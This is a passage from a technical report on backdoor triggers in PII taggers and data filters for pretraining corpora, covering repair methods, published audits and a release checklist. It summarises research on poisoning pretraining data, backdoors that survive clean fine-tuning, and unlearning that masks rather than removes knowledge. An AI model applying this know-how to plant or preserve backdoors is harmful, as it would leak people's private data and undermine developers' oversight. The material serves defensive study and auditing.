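The footer therefore causes the tagger to miss about 88,000 extra spans. The recall of 0.10 comes from a paired test on 200 passages, so it could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.15, which would mean the tagger misses between 85,000 and 93,000 spans in total.

The tagger also misses about 4 million spans in the other documents for ordinary reasons, so the footer adds about 2% to the total. Counting spans understates the harm, because a name beside a phone number is more useful to a stranger than either alone. If misses within a document are independent, the tagger misses both the name and the phone number in 81% of documents with the footer (0.9²) and in 0.04% of the others (0.02²). That makes about 40,500 documents with the footer and 40,000 without it, so a footer on one document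 in 2,000 roughly doubles the number of documents where the tagger misses both.

### Re-tagging part of the corpus or all of it

Once the team knows the trigger, it can search for the 50,000 documents that contain it and tag only those again, since the trigger can't have affected the rest. The team can still use the old tagger if it deletes the footer from a copy of each document, tags the copy, and masks the same spans in the original. Without the footer, the tagger's recall returns to 0.98, and it misses about 2,000 spans instead of 90,000.

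Re-tagging only the affected documents takes very little compute. If a document averages 3,000 characters, the affected documents total 150 megabytes and the whole corpus totals 300 gigabytes. The *StarCoder* tagger processed about a gigabyte per GPU-hour. At that speed, one GPU would re-tag the affected documents in nine minutes and the whole corpus in 300 hours.

The search has to cover the text as the tagger received it, before any deduplication. It should include near matches, because re-tagging a harmless document takes almost no effort, while missing 5% of the affected ones would leave about 4,400 extra spans in the corpus. If the trigger causes over-masking, the team also needs the unmasked originals, since a placeholder doesn't record the word it replaced.

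An unknown trigger is harder to deal with. For example, the team might discover that someone altered the tagger's weights, but not what the change does. Any document could then be affected, so the team has to retag the whole corpus with a tagger it has better reason to trust. If it knows when the altered file came into use, it may be able to retag only the documents processed since then. Differences between the old and new tags can also help reveal the trigger.

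Cleaning the corpus doesn't change a language model that has already trained on it. Developers sometimes try to make such a model forget material by training it further or editing it, which they call unlearning. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a test of 23 public models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge about cyberattacks. Their scores on a multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Phone numbers might behave differently from knowledge about cyberattacks, but it is still much better to find a leak before training the language model than afterwards.

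### Filters that accept or reject whole documents

A trigger in a quality filter changes which documents enter the corpus, so the team has to count documents instead of spans. It also needs to know how many of the affected documents would have passed the other filters. HalfLife, a method from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, makes this kind of estimate for text that outsiders post in comment sections. It multiplies three probabilities:

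P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The second and third are each conditional on a page having passed the previous stage. To avoid posting on real websites, the researchers took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with test text, and ran the pages through the tools and filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*.

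| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section (181,857 pages sampled) | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three shares multiply to about 5.5%, so the estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

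The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its measurements produce 0.13%. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

The first factor may be too high, because a site with comments may block automated posts or require an account. In a separate count in the same paper, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. The filtering shares come from a single pipeline, and the shares from another builder's pipeline could differ a lot.

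The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a trigger in the quality filter could do. Suppose a phrase made the filter accept every page that reached it. The last share would rise from 47.1% to 100%, and inclusion would rise to

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28%

That is roughly double. I calculated it from the published shares, since the researchers did not test a filter with a trigger, and it is an upper limit for this pipeline because the pages would still have to pass the other filters. A trigger helps an attacker more when the filter is stricter. If a filter normally kept 10% of pages, a phrase that always got a page through could increase inclusion tenfold.

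A trigger that makes the filter reject pages needs a different repair. Suppose 50,000 pages with the footer reach the quality filter, which would normally keep 23,550 of them. If the footer makes the filter accept them all, the corpus gains 26,450 unwanted pages, which the team can find and score again. If the filter rejects them all instead, the corpus loses 23,550 good pages, and the team can't find them by searching the finished corpus. It can restore them only if it stored the rejected pages or can extract them from the crawl again.

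### How much poison the filters stop

A working quality filter removes some poisoned text, but how much depends on how closely the poison resembles ordinary writing. The classifier in *Winter Soldier* rejected all the poisoned texts, which were strings of unrelated word fragments that a person would also have thrown out. In one test in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, filtering removed some harmful examples from fine-tuning data but raised their share of what remained, because it removed a larger share of the good examples. In the HalfLife tests, pages with planted comments survived the filters slightly less often (5.5%) than pages with their original comments (7.2%).

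Rewriting is more effective against odd strings. Some builders have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their style. When the HalfLife researchers did this to poisoned pages, a nonsense trigger word survived in 6.7% of them, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. For PII, rewriting before tagging could remove a strange footer before it affects the tagger, whereas rewriting afterwards could remove the footer but keep the name that the tagger missed.

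*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters need near-perfect recall to stop this kind of attack. If 0.1% of a corpus were poison and a filter caught 99% of that poison, the remaining 0.001% would still be twice the smallest amount the researchers tested. At that smallest amount, the model produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. This result comes from one training run, so it shows that a filter can leave a working backdoor behind but gives only a rough idea of the backdoor's strength.

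### Correcting the labels and retraining

If the trigger came from faulty labels, the obvious repair is to correct them and retrain the tagger from the base model. The best evidence that cleaning the data works comes from models that write code. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which takes unsafe code written by a model and looks for the training files it learned the pattern from. The tool summarises the unsafe logic, searches the training data for the 500 closest matches, and has a language model judge each one. In a pool of more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples. Removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

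Correcting the faulty passages is safer than deleting them if the search was incomplete. Suppose the tagger's team finds only 380 of the 400 passages. If it deletes those, the only passages left with the footer are 20 with missing labels. The tagger could still learn from them that the footer means "no PII", though 20 examples may be too few. If the team corrects the 380 instead, 95% of the passages with the footer have the right labels, and the tagger fits the data best by marking names there as it does elsewhere.

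If every corrected passage contains PII, the tagger might learn to treat the footer as a sign of PII and start marking harmless words near it. The team can prevent this by adding some passages with the footer but no PII. It should also compare the old and new taggers on ordinary text, because retraining can change decisions unrelated to the footer.

### Replacing the base model

Training the tagger on correct labels may not remove a backdoor that came from the base model. The main evidence is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which reached the press in November 2026. The backdoors in its agents survived three stages of training on clean data. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, attacks using a trigger that looks like an ordinary file path had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. When the trigger was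 a rare string, the success rate after the third stage was 10.5%.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. A tagger produces the same output every time it runs on a given text, so 92.7% can't be treated as a trigger effect rate.

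The backdoor was also hard to detect before clean training, because the poisoned base models rarely produced the command. They had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The first stage of clean training taught them that format, and the backdoor became visible. An auditor who finds no backdoor in a base model therefore can't assume that a tagger built from it will be clean.

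The team should therefore choose a replacement with a different origin, and a larger or smaller version of the same model may not qualify. In *Winter Soldier*, poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes, and poison made with larger models worked better on the smallest one. All these models used the same tokenizer, and the researchers did not test whether the poison would transfer to a model with a different one. Base models from different developers may also have been trained on the same public web text, so the team should check each model's training data as well as its developer.

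Replacing the base model means repeating all of the tagger's training, and the new base model may have faults of its own. Replacing it also won't remove the trigger if the labels caused it, because the new tagger would learn the trigger again from the same passages.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Further training on clean data takes much less compute, and it's the only kind of retraining available to someone who downloaded the tagger without its training set. But clean data don't contain the trigger, so they do little to change how the tagger responds to it, as is also true with a tampered base model.

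The agents' backdoors survived such training, and the length triggers that Wen and colleagues planted partly survived it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a more encouraging result for models poisoned to favour one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift in preference, and the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

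The larger models lost more of the poison's effect in one set of experiments, but their backdoors worked better in the other. The kind of poison may explain the difference. A preference for one company affects answers to ordinary questions without a trigger, so clean training might weaken it, whereas the agents' backdoor stayed inactive on ordinary text. A tagger that misses names only near a footer has a backdoor more like the agents', so a team shouldn't count on clean fine-tuning to remove an unknown trigger.

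A backdoor is easier to repair when the trigger is known. The team can put the footer into a few thousand correctly labelled passages, half of them with PII, and fine-tune the tagger on these together with ordinary text. The footer makes the tagger's errors appear during training, so training can correct them. The ordinary text matters because a small fine-tuning set can change a tagger a great deal, as Privacy Filter's results on medical and legal texts showed.

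### Overwriting suspect embeddings

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, BTU, meant to remove a trigger that nobody has identified. BTU requires the training data. It relies on the observation that when training updates only the embeddings, those of trigger tokens move much further than others, because the trigger is an easy way to predict the label.

BTU trains the embeddings in three rounds and flags the tokens that moved furthest in each. The first round keeps the rest of the network in place but frozen. The second uses only the embeddings and the output layer, and the third repeats this after removing the tokens flagged in the second, in order to expose less obvious triggers. BTU then repairs each flagged token one dimension at a time:

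new valueᵢ = trained valueᵢ, if it moved by less than d

new valueᵢ = padding valueᵢ, otherwise

Here d is the average distance that embeddings moved, and the padding value comes from a meaningless filler token. Suppose d is 0.05 and a token's embedding went from (0.20, −0.10) to (0.22, 0.35). BTU keeps the first number, which moved by 0.02, and replaces the second, which moved by 0.45, with the padding value. A short round of fine-tuning on clean data then repairs some of the accidental damage.

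Jiang and colleagues tested BTU on film reviews, offensive language and news topics, against triggers that used rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. BTU cut the success rate of the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers to below 10% on all three datasets. It also weakened the other two triggers, which partly depended on common words such as "when" and "if". Accuracy was lower after BTU treated the rare-word attack than after it treated the fixed-sentence attack, because it flagged more harmless tokens and lost the useful information in them.

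That side effect could be worse in a PII tagger. Some of the flagged tokens might be pieces of surnames or place names, and overwriting them could make the tagger miss people with those names. The forum footer would also be a difficult target. It consists mostly of common words whose embeddings the tagger uses on every page. It appears in only 0.08% of the training passages, whereas 10% of the data was poisoned in the experiment that showed the difference between trigger tokens and others. Jiang and colleagues tested only classifiers that give a whole text one label, so a team trying BTU on a tagger would have to check recall for rare names separately.

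### Steering the tagger's activations

Steering pushes a model's behaviour one way or the other without changing its weights. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its internal activations. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction, built from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to detect backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

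A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but users of a suspect model don't normally know the trigger. If a tagger's team does know it and it is a string, deleting the string from the tagger's copy of the page is simpler and more reliable than steering. Steering might be more useful when the trigger is a writing style, which the team can't simply delete. The team could average the tagger's activations on the same passages with and without the style, then subtract the difference between the two averages from the tagger's activations when it runs.

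Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers. Token-level F1 could similarly hide damage to a tagger. If steering made the tagger leave the last token of many names untagged, most tokens would still have the right label, but pieces of surnames would remain in the corpus. After any repair, the team should measure exact-span F1 as well as token-level F1.

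### Testing the repaired tagger

The simplest check is to repeat the paired test that exposed the trigger. If the repaired tagger finds 196 spans without the footer and still finds all of them with it, the trigger effect rate in the test is zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, since at that rate the tagger would still find all 196 spans about 5% of the time. The footer would then cause at most about 1,500 extra missed spans across the 50,000 documents that contain it.

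A repair can hide the tagger's response to a footer without removing it, so a good result on the exact footer isn't enough. According to Infobae, the unlearning methods with the best benchmark results worked much like a backdoor. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, and the resulting noise disrupted the model's answers. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back. A tagger could likewise learn to ignore one exact line and still react to the same line with a different year. The team should test shortened, reordered and reworded footers, and check whether the raw scores for names still fall when one of these variants is present.

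Anyone who fine-tunes the repaired tagger later should repeat these tests, in case the new training undoes the repair.

### Adding a second tagger

A team that can't rule out an unknown trigger can run two taggers and mask whatever either of them marks. A span then stays in the corpus only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

Suppose tagger A misses 2% of spans on ordinary pages and 90% on pages with the footer, while tagger B misses 5% on both. If their misses are independent, both taggers miss 0.1% of spans on ordinary pages and 4.5% on pages with the footer. Removing every span that either tagger flags would then leave 4,500 of the 100,000 spans in the affected documents, compared with 90,000 using tagger A alone.

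This protection depends on the second factor in the formula. If A and B start from the same base model and the trigger was already in it, B is likely to miss the same names as A:

| Second tagger | Its recall near the footer | Spans that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90,000 |
| Different base model, independent misses | 0.95 | 4,500 |
| Same base model with the trigger, same misses | 0.10 | 90,000 |

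The two taggers could still disagree about many ordinary names and so look like independent checks. Whether a shared base model does harm depends on where the trigger came from. If it came from A's labels and B learned from different labels, B should still find the names that A misses. If the same language model labeled the training data for both, they could share a fault even with different base models.

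If two taggers each have a precision of 0.94 and never make the same false mark, masking everything that either one marks lowers precision to about 0.89 and raises recall from 0.98 to 0.999. Where builders delete documents with many PII spans, the extra false marks would remove more harmless pages.

For quality filters, the team would keep a page only if two filters both accept it. A page containing a phrase that fools one filter would still have to pass the other. The three educational filters that preferred Wikipedia style would be a poor choice because they share a base model.

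## What dataset builders check before release

After a team repairs its tagger and cleans its corpus, it has to decide what to check before release and what to publish about those checks. Existing papers and dataset cards offer limited guidance. Builders usually describe how they remove PII, and some measure how accurately, but no builder is known to have published a search for triggers in a PII tagger.

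### Corpora cleaned with patterns

Soldaini and colleagues found e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in Dolma's web pages using patterns that need no annotators or training labels, and anyone can read the patterns because the toolkit is public. They masked spans in only 0.02% of documents and deleted another 0.001% that contained more than five such spans. If those shares apply to the 3.7 billion web documents in the finished corpus, they come to about 750,000 masked documents and 37,000 deleted ones.

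Other parts of Dolma had different rules. Reddit posts are short, so the builders deleted any post with PII. For code, they also ran detect-secrets, a tool that looks for passwords and access keys, and deleted every file with a match. They added peS2o, an existing collection of academic papers, without changes.

Soldaini and colleagues tested whether these choices mattered by training 1.2-billion-parameter language models on differently processed data and comparing their benchmark scores. Masking spans and deleting documents gave the same results, which is unsurprising when so few documents were affected. The comparison measures harm to the language model but doesn't show how many phone numbers the patterns missed. They also note that nobody could inspect the whole corpus by hand, and they planned a tool for people who want their data removed.

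FineWeb's builders also use patterns. According to the dataset's card, they replace e-mail addresses and public IP addresses but not phone numbers, because patterns for those produced too many false positives. For ROOTS, the multilingual corpus used to train the language model BLOOM, the builders used patterns for e-mail addresses, IP addresses, user handles and long identifying numbers in text from web crawls.

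None of these patterns matches ordinary names, so all three pipelines would leave the name in the bicycle advertisement. FineWeb's would also leave the phone number. Although patterns can't be trained to miss names beside a particular footer, these miss ordinary names on every page.

### Corpora cleaned with models

BigCode, the project behind *StarCoder*, has published more about its PII tagger than most dataset builders have about theirs. It trained the tagger, StarPII, on 12,000 source files labelled by crowd workers, and reported its accuracy for each type of PII. Anyone who accepts BigCode's terms can download the model and the labelled files. They could then test the tagger for triggers, examine its weights, and search the training data for the cause of any backdoor.

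*Common Corpus* measured and improved Presidio's detection of phone numbers, but it replaces PII with realistic invented values, which makes an outside audit harder. An auditor who finds a plausible phone number in the finished corpus can't tell whether the tagger missed it or the builders made it up.

For the academic PDFs in *Olmo 3*, which replaced peS2o, the builders set out to remove documents that contain sensitive identifiers, such as government ID numbers or login details, and documents that link a specific person to medical, biographical, location, employment or educational information. Human annotators helped identify which types of document were unsuitable for publication and which kinds of PII to consider. The builders found that detection worked only if it took the type of document into account. Measuring how often the filter puts a document in the wrong category is a separate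 task from the annotation that shaped those categories.

Builders who use a ready-made tagger depend on its developer's tests. De Bourcy and colleagues report Privacy Filter's accuracy by type of PII, by language and by format. On PII-Masking-300k, F1 by language ranges from 0.914 for Dutch to 0.934 for English. On synthetic texts in 13 other languages, it ranges from 0.758 for Hausa to 0.933 for Portuguese.

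The gap was larger in a simpler test, where a cue such as "my home landline number" came just before the PII. Recall was 0.956 in English and 0.715 in Turkish, so the tagger missed more than six times as much PII in Turkish. If the card's other figure for English, 0.863, is the right one, the tagger missed about twice as much in Turkish. The card also warns that the tagger may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but gives no recall figures for names of different origins.

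Besides the formatting tests described earlier, de Bourcy and colleagues tried three smaller sets. Recall was 0.962 on 46 examples where an emoji replaced a word, 0.935 on 31 where an emoji replaced a symbol, and 0.958 on 24 with very short names such as "J. Lin". Sets this small could easily miss an uncommon failure. The card reports no test for backdoors. Outsiders can test the tagger because OpenAI released the weights, but they can't trace a trigger to its source because OpenAI describes the training data only in outline.

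### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a trained filter. The filter removes biology texts that might help someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't look for PII, but the team also had to check a filter on far more text than people can read.

The filter has two stages:

- A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms checks every document. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the terms from research papers that experts had classed as risky.
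- Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the model ModernBERT-Large. It splits long documents into pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

The blocklist passed 91.58% of pretraining documents without sending them to the classifier, so a trigger in the classifier could affect at most 8.42% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tried deleting everything the blocklist flagged. That version has no classifier to backdoor, but it removed 9.36% of documents from the data for the final training phase, compared with 4.96% for the blocklist and classifier together.

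The labels came from several places, and the team published the numbers for each. The test set had 30,330 documents:

| Source of the test documents | Risky | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Existing expert-built collection | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions made by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |

The rewritten versions present a paper as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article, because a classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same material in other formats. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so that the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of something it had trained on. Developers of PII taggers should likewise keep passages made from one template in the same split.

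The blocklist's error rates were:

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-built collection and rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The second recall figure looks like evidence that the blocklist works on web text, but the team had chosen the web documents from those that the blocklist escalated. It could hardly miss any of them. The arithmetic agrees:

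missed without web documents = 9,782 × (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 194

missed with web documents = 10,809 × (1 − 0.9821) ≈ 193

Allowing for rounding, the blocklist missed the same number of documents both times and caught all 1,027 of the added ones, so recall rose only because the total grew. The test didn't include risky web pages that don't use the listed terms.

A PII team would make the same mistake if it measured recall only on passages that a pattern had already matched. It can avoid this by labeling a random sample of the text that the filter passed. If none of 3,000 such documents were risky, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. The pretraining data has about 375 million unflagged documents, so up to 375,000 of them could still be risky.

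The paper's description of the classifier doesn't include its precision or recall. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data for the final phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. A team can choose a threshold by how much text it removes, but that doesn't show how many of the classifier's decisions were right.

O'Brien and colleagues instead give strong evidence that the filter as a whole had an effect. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. With both stages used throughout, the average score on questions about risky biology fell from 39.66% to 30.50%, where guessing would give about 25%. The average general benchmark score rose slightly, from 56.05% to 57.37%.

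They also checked the benchmark. Three language models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone, so the team also reported results without those questions. The filtering took 2,880 GPU-hours (about a day and a half on 80 GPUs), which was less than 1% of the computation used for training.

These results would not reveal a trigger like the forum footer, because a few hundred wrongly accepted documents would barely change the language model's benchmark scores.

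### What outsiders found in C4 and the Pile

Outside auditors can look for things the builders didn't. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) searched two widely used corpora for personal information. C4 has 365 million English web documents, and the Pile combines 22 smaller datasets. C4's builders had filtered out pages with obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences, but a long list of people's phone numbers can pass all of those filters.

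The auditors ran Presidio and a set of regular expressions over both corpora. They then checked 200 detections from C4 by hand for each type of PII and each tool, 2,800 in total.

| Type | Presidio's detections in C4 | Presidio's precision | Patterns' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| E-mail address | 9.1 million | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 26.0% | 38.5% |
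| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Name | 1.4 billion | 52.0% | – |

Multiplying detections by precision gives about 18.7 million phone numbers and 9.0 million e-mail addresses in C4. For the rows with low precision, masking everything Presidio marked would have damaged a lot of harmless text. For example, it often labelled a single colon as an IP address.

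C4 may contain social security numbers even though the measured precision was 0%. If 1.5% of the 2.4 million detections were real, or about 35,000, a sample of 200 would still contain no real ones about 5% of the time. Subramani and colleagues also think that C4 probably contains some.

Before checking individual detections, the auditors read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, which had 999 to 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile numbers with the owners' names and phone companies. Eight were US voter lists with names, addresses and voter numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions. Many of the others were harmless lists of things like book or product numbers.

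A rule like Dolma's, which deletes documents with more than five PII spans, should remove the phone lists, but it could miss a voter list because Dolma's patterns don't look for names, street addresses or voter numbers. It also leaves most documents with PII to be masked, since about 98% of those in C4 had six detections or fewer.

The audit found about one e-mail address for every 41 documents in C4. Even if each document with an address had five, about 0.5% of documents would contain addresses, more than 20 times the share that Dolma's patterns changed. The shares needn't match, because the corpora come from different years and were filtered differently, but the gap is large. Dolma's patterns may miss many addresses, earlier steps may have removed the pages that contained them, or the two teams may have counted differently. Counting e-mail addresses by hand in a few thousand Dolma pages,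 before and after masking, would help explain the gap.

Soldaini and colleagues cite this audit to explain why they looked for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, which they say can be detected with high precision. The hand check supports this for e-mail addresses and phone numbers, at least with Presidio, but most of the IP addresses that each tool flagged were false alarms. Dolma's patterns may be more precise than the auditors', but the main paper doesn't report their precision.

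Subramani and colleagues could not measure recall, because that would have required a sample in which someone had marked all the PII. They also did the checking themselves, since showing the text to crowd workers would have exposed people's details again, and they decided not to publish the labelled sample. Other builders face the same conflict, because publishing labels on real text lets outsiders trace a trigger but also shows them where to find people's private details. Restricted access, as BigCode offers, is a reasonable compromise.

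### What outsiders found in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions. CommonPool's curators had warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. To reduce the harm, the curators ran the face detector SCRFD on the images, and their download script blurs the faces it found unless the user turns this off. In their tests, SCRFD had a recall of 90.53% and a precision of 75.87%, compared with 93.75% and 86.09% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition.

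Hong and colleagues compared the same two detectors on the dataset itself. From a random 0.1% of CommonPool, they took 100,000 images and ran Rekognition on them. It found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset:

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

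The auditors' 95% confidence interval is 100 million to 119 million images. The true number is probably higher, because they never saw faces that both detectors missed. However, most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise.

The missed faces were also, on average, smaller, darker and, by Rekognition's estimate, younger than the ones SCRFD found, a difference that a single recall figure does not show.

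The images also contained personal details that face blurring doesn't remove. The auditors extracted the text inside the images and searched it for words such as "resume". Of 3,634 images they could download, 805 showed a legible resume that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of those, they found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn. That implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such images in the full dataset. They also found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

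About 102,000 images in the 0.1% sample had location fields in their attached camera data, and 28.6% of those that the auditors re-examined gave exact coordinates. At that rate, the full dataset would have about 29 million images with exact locations. Text corpora have a similar gap if the tagger reads only the page's text, because many also store each page's web address, which can contain someone's full name.

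CommonPool includes the position of every detected face so that a script can blur it, but anyone can use those positions to extract the faces. A list of the spans that a PII tagger marked would be just as useful to someone looking for personal details. Builders can keep such a list for their own audits, but they shouldn't release it with the corpus.

By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times. Even if the curators correct their own copy, they can't recall those already downloaded.

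### Five checks compared

The table compares what builders and developers have published about five checks relevant to triggers. "None known" means no published result is known, though the builders may still have done the check.

| Tagger or filter | Accuracy by subgroup | Paired trigger tests | Weight search | Label provenance | Verified model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns for Dolma, FineWeb and ROOTS | None known | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
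| StarPII | By type of PII | None known | None known | Crowd workers; files available on request | None known |
| *Common Corpus* | Phone numbers | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| *Olmo 3* PDF filter | None known | None known | None known | Annotators shaped the categories | None known |
| *Deep Ignorance* filter | Blocklist only, by source of test documents | None known | None known | Counts for each source | None known |
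| Privacy Filter | By type, language and format | Partial: position of cues | Card reports none | In outline | Card gives none |

Here, a model file is verified if it has a signature, or if the developer has published its hash somewhere other than the download page. The hash Hugging Face shows for each large file therefore doesn't count.

Privacy Filter's card comes closest to a paired trigger test where it compares cue positions, but its adversarial formatting tests lack matching versions in normal format.

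Readers can tell whether anyone did the check only where the entry in the weight-search column is "not applicable", because a regular expression has no weights to search. The other entries are ambiguous because a company may keep a security test private to avoid helping attackers, and researchers often leave out a test that found nothing. A builder can remove the doubt by stating that the team did not test for triggers, or that it tested 1,000 common lines and found none with an effect above 5%. The second statement is more useful because it lets readers judge how much the test could have missed.

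### Official guidance

Two official documents from 2025 address some of the questions the table leaves open. The first, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST. It treats tampered data and models as supply-chain risks. For datasets that users assemble from web links, it suggests that the supplier publish hashes and users check each download against them. It also recommends safe file formats and scans of model files, and describes trigger inversion and model inspection as defences against backdoors.

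CommonPool includes a hash for each image, so a user can check whether someone has replaced the picture at its URL. This check doesn't flag a passport photo that was there from the start, because an unchanged photo still matches its hash.

The other document, *AI Data Security*, comes from the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations record where data came from, check its integrity with hashes and sign later revisions. It also advises customers to ask suppliers for assurances that the suppliers' data and models contain no known compromised material.

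That last request is weak because a supplier who never looked for a trigger can honestly say they know of none, as the team in the footer example could. A customer learns more by asking which tests the supplier ran and how strong a trigger would have to be for those tests to find it.

Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a trigger effect rate that a PII tagger must stay below.

### A release checklist

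The times below are rough estimates. GPU times are based on a tagger that processes a gigabyte of text per hour, as the *StarCoder* tagger did, and reading times are based on a minute per passage. Working times are guesses for someone who already knows the pipeline.

A team can measure recall by subgroup by inserting invented names and numbers into copies of real pages and counting how many the tagger misses. The team knows where the invented PII is, so it doesn't have to label anything. With 200 insertions per source and a recall of 0.95, the margin of error is about three percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a source where recall has fallen to 0.10. The sources should include mirrors and other small sites as far as the budget allows, because a test of only the ten largest would miss the footer example.

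| Check | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Verified model file | Record the tagger's hash and decoder settings, and keep a copy. *Under an hour* | Sign each version and publish its hash on a separate site. *A few days to set up* |
| Label provenance | Note the source, annotator and prompt for each batch; ask the developer of a downloaded tagger for the same. *An hour per batch* | Have a model from another developer relabel everything. *About 75 million tokens of input for 500,000 passages* |
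| Reading the output | Check 200 marked spans for each of three common types, and the 20 documents with the most spans. *About 10 hours, plus the long documents* | Check 200 for each of eight types, and the 100 documents with the most spans. *About 27 hours, plus the long documents* |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Insert invented PII into 200 pages from each of 10 sources. *A day's work, under a minute of GPU time* | Do the same for 1,000 sources, languages and page layouts. *A week's work, under an hour of GPU time* |
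| Paired trigger tests | Test the 1,000 most common recurring lines in 50 carriers each. *Two days' work, about a minute of GPU time* | Test 100,000 lines, every token in the vocabulary and a range of text lengths. *One or two weeks' work, about 4 GPU-hours* |
| Second detector | Run patterns on a million passages and rank the lines that recur where they disagree with the tagger. *A day's work* | Run another learned tagger on a million documents and read 1,500 disagreements. *About 3 GPU-hours and 25 hours of reading* |
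| Weight search | Leave it out, and state this in the dataset card. *No cost* | Search for strings that hide each of eight types of PII, from five starting points each. *About 10 GPU-hours plus the gradient calculations, and several weeks to adapt the tools* |
| Originals and rejected pages | Store them privately so that a later repair is possible. *300 GB for 100 million documents of 3,000 characters* | Do the same for the raw crawl. *About 200 TB for a corpus like Dolma* |
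| Outside audit | Publish the settings, the results and a list of checks not done. *Half a day* | Give outside auditors access to the tagger, labels and a sample of the output before release. *Several weeks* |

Computing time is a small part of the work for most of these checks. For a small team, the paired tests take two days, mostly spent writing varied carrier texts and reading the results, and need only about a minute on one graphics processor. A team with time for only one trigger test should choose the paired tests, because they work on a downloaded tagger and look for triggers among strings that appear in the corpus.

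Teams should repeat the tests that run the tagger whenever they change its weights, its decoder settings or the software that extracts text from HTML. A new extraction tool can keep a footer that the old one dropped, and if that footer contains a trigger, a tagger that passed every earlier test may start to miss names.
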